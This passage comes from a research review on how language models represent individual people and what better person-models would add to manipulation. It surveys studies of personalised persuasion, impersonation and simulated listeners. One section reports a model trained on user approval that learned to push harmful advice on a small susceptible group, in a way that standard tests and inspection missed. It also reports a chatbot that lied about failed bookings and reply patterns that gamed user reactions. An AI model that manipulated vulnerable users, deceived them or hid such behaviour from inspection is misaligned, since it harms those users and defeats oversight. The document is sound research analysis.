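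When the model played a distinctive character such as Shakespeare, the best predictor of its answer was how much more certain it was of a text's next words as that character than as the assistant. Comparing its certainty as Shakespeare with its certainty as the character who wrote the text predicted the answer less well. G. also replaced the assistant with each of the 22 characters, and none was as consistently useful for comparison. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model playing Shakespeare judges what sounds like him partly by contrast with its own usual voice.

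The assistant axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but not whether it has moved towards the person it is imitating. Steering Llama and another model strongly away from the assistant made them speak like mystics, whoever they were supposed to be. A model could also be at the same point on the axis when imitating two retired nurses with opposite views on vaccine mandates.

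Models could still represent individuals despite the small number of dimensions. Lu and colleagues studied types such as "teenager" and "hermit", and averaged each one over as many as 1,200 answers, which removes most of the detail. In ordinary conversations, these dimensions explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers, but it could also include a person's particular opinions.

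### Predicting and editing one person's judgements

None of these experiments identified an internal representation of one individual that predicts that person's new judgements and, when edited, changes the judgements the model gives as that person. Personality Latents comes closest. It finds a vector for a specific person that changes what the model writes, and another person's vector doesn't work as well. But Cho and Cheong tested whether the answers expressed broad traits, not whether the person would have given them.

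For a more demanding test, researchers could use this method to fit a latent to the retired nurse's posts after removing everything about vaccines and drug companies, then have the model predict her views on the mandate and the free hospital equipment. They would need to compare its predictions with the most common answers and with predictions from a latent fitted to another nurse of the same age and politics. If only her own latent predicted her unusual answers, it would have to contain information about her beyond what she shares with her group.

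A model may represent the nurse accurately without having a single vector that summarizes her. If her interview is in the prompt, the model may represent her distrust only while it answers a question to which her account of the ward is relevant. Researchers would then have to edit the activations that represent that account instead of a single summary vector.

An edit that changes the simulated nurse's answer doesn't by itself show that the model represents her reasons. If reducing a general "distrust of manufacturers" direction makes her accept a booster, the model may only have learned that trusting people accept boosters. To check, suppose her neighbour also distrusts manufacturers but refuses boosters only because he is afraid of needles. If the model represents why each of them refuses, the same edit should change her answer but not his. If both answers change, the model is applying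 a rule about people in general.

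## What better models of individuals would add to manipulation

A manipulator only needs a model to predict what the retired nurse will do, whether the model represents her reasons or just a rule about people like her. How accurate the predictions must be depends on the kind of manipulation.

Choosing the message that will persuade one particular person is the most demanding task. If a campaign has ten leaflets in favour of the vaccine mandate and wants to send the same one to the whole country, it only needs to know which works best on average. Sending the nurse a different one makes sense only if a model can predict how her response to each leaflet differs from the average. For example, a leaflet that praises the manufacturer's record might persuade most people but infuriate her. Such predictions depend on person-specific structure, which digital twins mostly fail to capture.

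Exploiting a known weakness takes only a single fact about a person or a group label, not a detailed model of them. For example, a fraudster who learns that someone is lonely, in debt or recently bereaved can use a script that works on many people in that situation. Chatbots already represent labels such as income and emotional state internally, and researchers can read and edit those representations.

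Impersonation involves modeling the person being impersonated rather than the victim. Someone who writes to the nurse's sister as the nurse has to copy the nurse's style and know a few facts about her life. The nurse's beliefs and reactions matter only when the sister asks about something that depends on them.

### Whether deception needs a model of the listener

Some AI safety researchers argue that sustained deception requires a detailed model of the person being deceived. They compare it to a long-running fraud, in which a con artist has to keep the victim's trust for weeks and one claim the victim doesn't believe can end the fraud. Each new lie must fit the earlier ones and whatever else the victim knows. To choose such lies, the con artist must predict what this victim will believe, which requires knowing far more about her than her age and gender. If the researchers are right, a chatbot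 that models its users better could also deceive them more effectively.

But a persuader may not need a model of the specific listener if it argues well in general or can adjust as the listener responds. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular missing facts, but will prefer another if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to decide what to reveal based on what the target knows and wants, which it can see in some games and has to ask about in others.

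The persuaders were people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that reasons strictly from assigned values | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
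| | Shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's state of mind. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked more questions and revealed only 2.5. Against real people whose views were hidden, o3 asked less than one question per game but still persuaded about half of them. People volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 had less need to ask. They also tolerated being told too much, which would have led the program to choose a proposal other than o3's. When Moore and colleagues fed the program the facts o3 had revealed to the role-players in the hidden condition, it would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of games.

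This is good evidence that a model can persuade someone in a single conversation without first working out their beliefs, but weaker evidence about long deceptions, because no lie had to last for weeks. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned badly over several steps, and the strongest models of December 2026 might do better.

The last row of the table supports the opposite view. Showing o3 the target's survey answers raised its success from 43% to 94%, so information about the listener may be very useful to a persuader that doesn't gather it itself. But those figures come from 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the researchers include games they had excluded because the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers.

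### How much could better targeting gain?

An invented example gives a rough idea of what a better model would add to the choice of message. Suppose ten messages are equally persuasive on average, but their effects on any one person vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A model predicts the ten effects on the nurse, and its predictions correlate with the true effects at *r*. Sending her the message with the highest prediction, instead of a random one, then gains on average:

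$$\text{gain} \approx r \times 2 \times 1.54$$

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and imperfect predictions capture only a fraction *r* of that advantage. The gain is 0.6 points if *r* is 0.2, 2.3 points if it is 0.75, and 3.1 points with perfect predictions. The twins in the Columbia mega-study averaged an *r* of about 0.20, but that figure compares different people's answers to one question, not one person's responses to different messages. The gain grows slowly with the number of messages. With a hundred messages, 1.54 becomes 2.51, and the gain at an *r* of 0.2 rises to 1.0 points.

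The example assumes that the effects are independent and normally distributed. Real messages often share arguments, which would make their effects on one person more alike and leave less to gain from targeting. But if a few people respond extremely strongly to one message, a campaign whose model could find them would gain more than the formula suggests. The assumption that all ten messages are equally good on average also favours targeting. If one of them is best for almost everybody, a campaign can choose it without any personal data.

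The 2-point spread is the hardest assumption to check. Once someone has heard one argument, researchers can't return her to her earlier opinion to test another argument, so they can't observe all ten effects on the same person.

### The largest experiment on personalised persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received personal data about the participant. This always included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it and, in later experiments, details such as age, education, party and political knowledge.

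Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using this data. They put it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included it, and gave it to a second model that chose between possible replies. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. For comparison, the average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points.

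Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. It added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, about what targeting with an *r* of 0.75 would gain in the invented example. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tested, the number of claims correlated with persuasiveness at 0.76, although the confidence interval was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Two strategies that pay close attention to the listener did worse than the basic instruction. One tied the argument to the listener's moral values, and the other drew out the listener's views before arguing.

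The models could persuade people with inaccurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the inaccuracy itself didn't make the models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing.

The experiment doesn't show whether personal data helped so little because the models predicted individuals badly or because people respond to arguments in much the same way. In the invented example, a gain of 0.43 points could come from an *r* of 0.14 and a spread of 2 points, or from an *r* of 0.7 and a spread of only 0.4 points. If the predictions were poor, a better model of each person could eventually make targeting several times as effective, but even a perfect model would add little if people's responses hardly differ.

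### Experiments that suggest larger effects

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes persuasion more effective comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates they gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4's odds of increasing its opponent's agreement were over 80% higher than a human debater's. If a human had a 50% chance of doing so, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 64%.

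*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) quotes this figure as 81.2% and presents it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, but the comparison was with human debaters. Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant. This hints that the data helped, but a significant result and a non-significant one can differ by very little. There is little other work to compare this result with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models and people were about equally persuasive across seven studies, but Salvi and colleagues' study was the only one of the seven that tested personalisation.

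Matz and colleagues (2024) compared personalised messages with non-personalised ones. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles did better in four studies. People rated these messages more highly and were willing to pay or donate more.

Meguellati and colleagues compared advertisements written by AI with ones written by human experts. When both tailored their advertisements to people high in openness or neuroticism, 400 participants liked them about equally. When both used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, 800 participants preferred the AI's advertisements 59.1% of the time. The format of the advertisements also changed between the two experiments, so the results don't prove that AI is better at general appeals than at tailoring.

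In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, and some matched the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Others, included as a swap control, matched a profile that was wrong on these traits. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

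In the first experiment, with 658 participants, posts for the right profile raised no more money than generic ones, while posts for the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, posts for the right profile received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The advantage over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

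Personal data can also come from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which always took the opposite side. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupils. Before participants knew about this, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had them.

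However, the model with the measurements, unlike the other version, was also instructed to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions, and this more assertive style alone might have been enough to make it persuasive. Giving it another person's heart rate with the same instructions would show whether the right person's signals mattered. Even if they did, reacting to a faster pulse as it happens doesn't require a lasting model of the individual.

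Personalisation might also build influence slowly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the participant, and a third had no personal data. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent, but these increases were no larger with the personalised versions.

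In the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from either personalised chatbot. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise must have caused at least some of the reluctance. The amount people revealed about themselves grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, which was one sign of a longer-term risk. The study didn't test manipulation, since none of the chatbots was trying to change anyone's mind for its own ends.

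### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared personalisation with different things. GPT-4's advantage over human debaters combines the value of personal data with the model's general skill at arguing. Comparing the right profile with a wrong one can also mislead. In the second donation experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts at 4.93 out of 7 when the profile was right, 4.55 when it was wrong and 4.94 when the post was generic. The wrong profile made posts less persuasive than generic ones, and the right profile made no improvement. Swapping profiles can show that personal data affects a message, but testing whether a manipulator gains from the data requires a comparison with the best generic message.

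The studies also measured different things. People can find a chatbot more persuasive without changing their minds as much, and in the headset experiment the effect on ratings of persuasiveness was more than twice the effect on opinions. That experiment had only 24 participants, and studies that small often overestimate the size of the significant effects they find.

Another explanation is that a conversation already supplies personal information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even a model without a profile could read everything the participant typed, so the profile may have added little. This would fit their finding that GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, although that difference could also arise because a conversation leaves more room for facts.

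The gain in Moore and colleagues' game may be large because the persuader learned what the target wanted out of an unfamiliar choice and controlled most of the missing facts about it. Opinions on long-running political issues rest on much more than one persuader can reveal or withhold. None of these persuasion experiments used personal data as rich as the two-hour interviews behind the best digital twins, so they don't rule out larger effects from much better models of individuals.

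### Choosing messages with a simulated listener

A persuader could try out messages on a simulation of the target before sending one. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing this on real people. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, they used this predictor to select the reply with the largest predicted effect from 12 or 20 candidates.

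The selection made open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. In the invented example, the spread between the messages would be smaller.

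The predictor sometimes also had the listener's personal data, which added less than one point. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting what persuades people in general at a given moment in a conversation, so the predictor was a kind of simulated listener but not a digital twin of a specific person.

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used digital twins, language models given a person's earlier ratings, to predict how 301 young smokers would rate messages about quitting. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45–49% of the time, depending on the question, while models without the person's earlier ratings did so at most 39% of the time.

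This gain from individual data could help a health service choose more useful messages. But Han and colleagues reanalysed ratings that smokers had already given, so the twins did not choose the messages that smokers received. A smoker may also rate a message as helpful and keep smoking.

Simulated listeners may agree too readily. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real users' conversations with simulated ones and found that real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, and became only slightly more sycophantic as the conversation went on. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots from their first reply. A persuader that practised on them could end up with arguments that work only on people who are eager to agree.

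### Models that learn which users to exploit

A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it to, if its training rewards it for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and who approved when it encouraged them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

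The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way and had the rest approve of sound advice. The descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

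This requires very little modelling of individuals. The chatbot only has to detect a cue that susceptible users share, which it learns to do in training because treating those users differently from others gets the most approval. It doesn't have to model why a particular user is susceptible or how that user's beliefs relate to each other.

Targeting a small group also makes the behaviour hard to notice. If 2% of users are affected, an inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. The chatbot with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

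Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but had a side effect in another. A ticket-booking chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After the filtering, it stopped lying but started talking users out of booking.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers decided how those users would respond. The results show that a model trained this way can find susceptible users who reward bad advice, if such users exist, but not how many real people reward it.

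The later *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a cruder problem in a model trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to messages such as "bye, sending love!" The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the strongest training, and it sometimes said goodbye over and over. The model learned to use a phrase that pleases users in general, and there was no sign that it singled anyone out. The evidence that models learn to target susceptible people therefore still comes from simulated users.

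### Impersonating someone to others

How well an impersonator must model a person depends on who is reading. To fool strangers, it may be enough to imitate the group the person belongs to. A fake statement from a hospital director, for example, mainly has to sound like a hospital director. Even with acquaintances, the best fine-tuned imitations passed as the real person in 44% of three-minute chats.

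A better model of a person would help an impersonator most when the message is out of character for that person. To write as the nurse and say she has lost her purse, the impersonator needs little more than her usual tone. To convince her sister that the nurse now supports the vaccine mandate, the impersonator would need a reason for the change of mind that fits what happened on the nurse's ward.

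The impersonator would also have to predict what the sister knows, because an invented visit or phone call could contradict her own memory. The argument about long deceptions therefore applies to both sisters. In practice, missing data may limit the impersonator more than poor modelling, since much of what the sisters share may appear only in their private messages. Someone who had stolen those messages could look up many of the answers without inferring anything about either woman.

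Short chats are a poor guide to whether an imitation would succeed in fraud. Participants in the three-minute chats knew they might be talking to an AI, which probably made them more suspicious than a real victim would be. But they had nothing to lose if they were wrong, and a request for money might make a relative look more closely or call to check. None of the three studies of imitation among friends included such a request.
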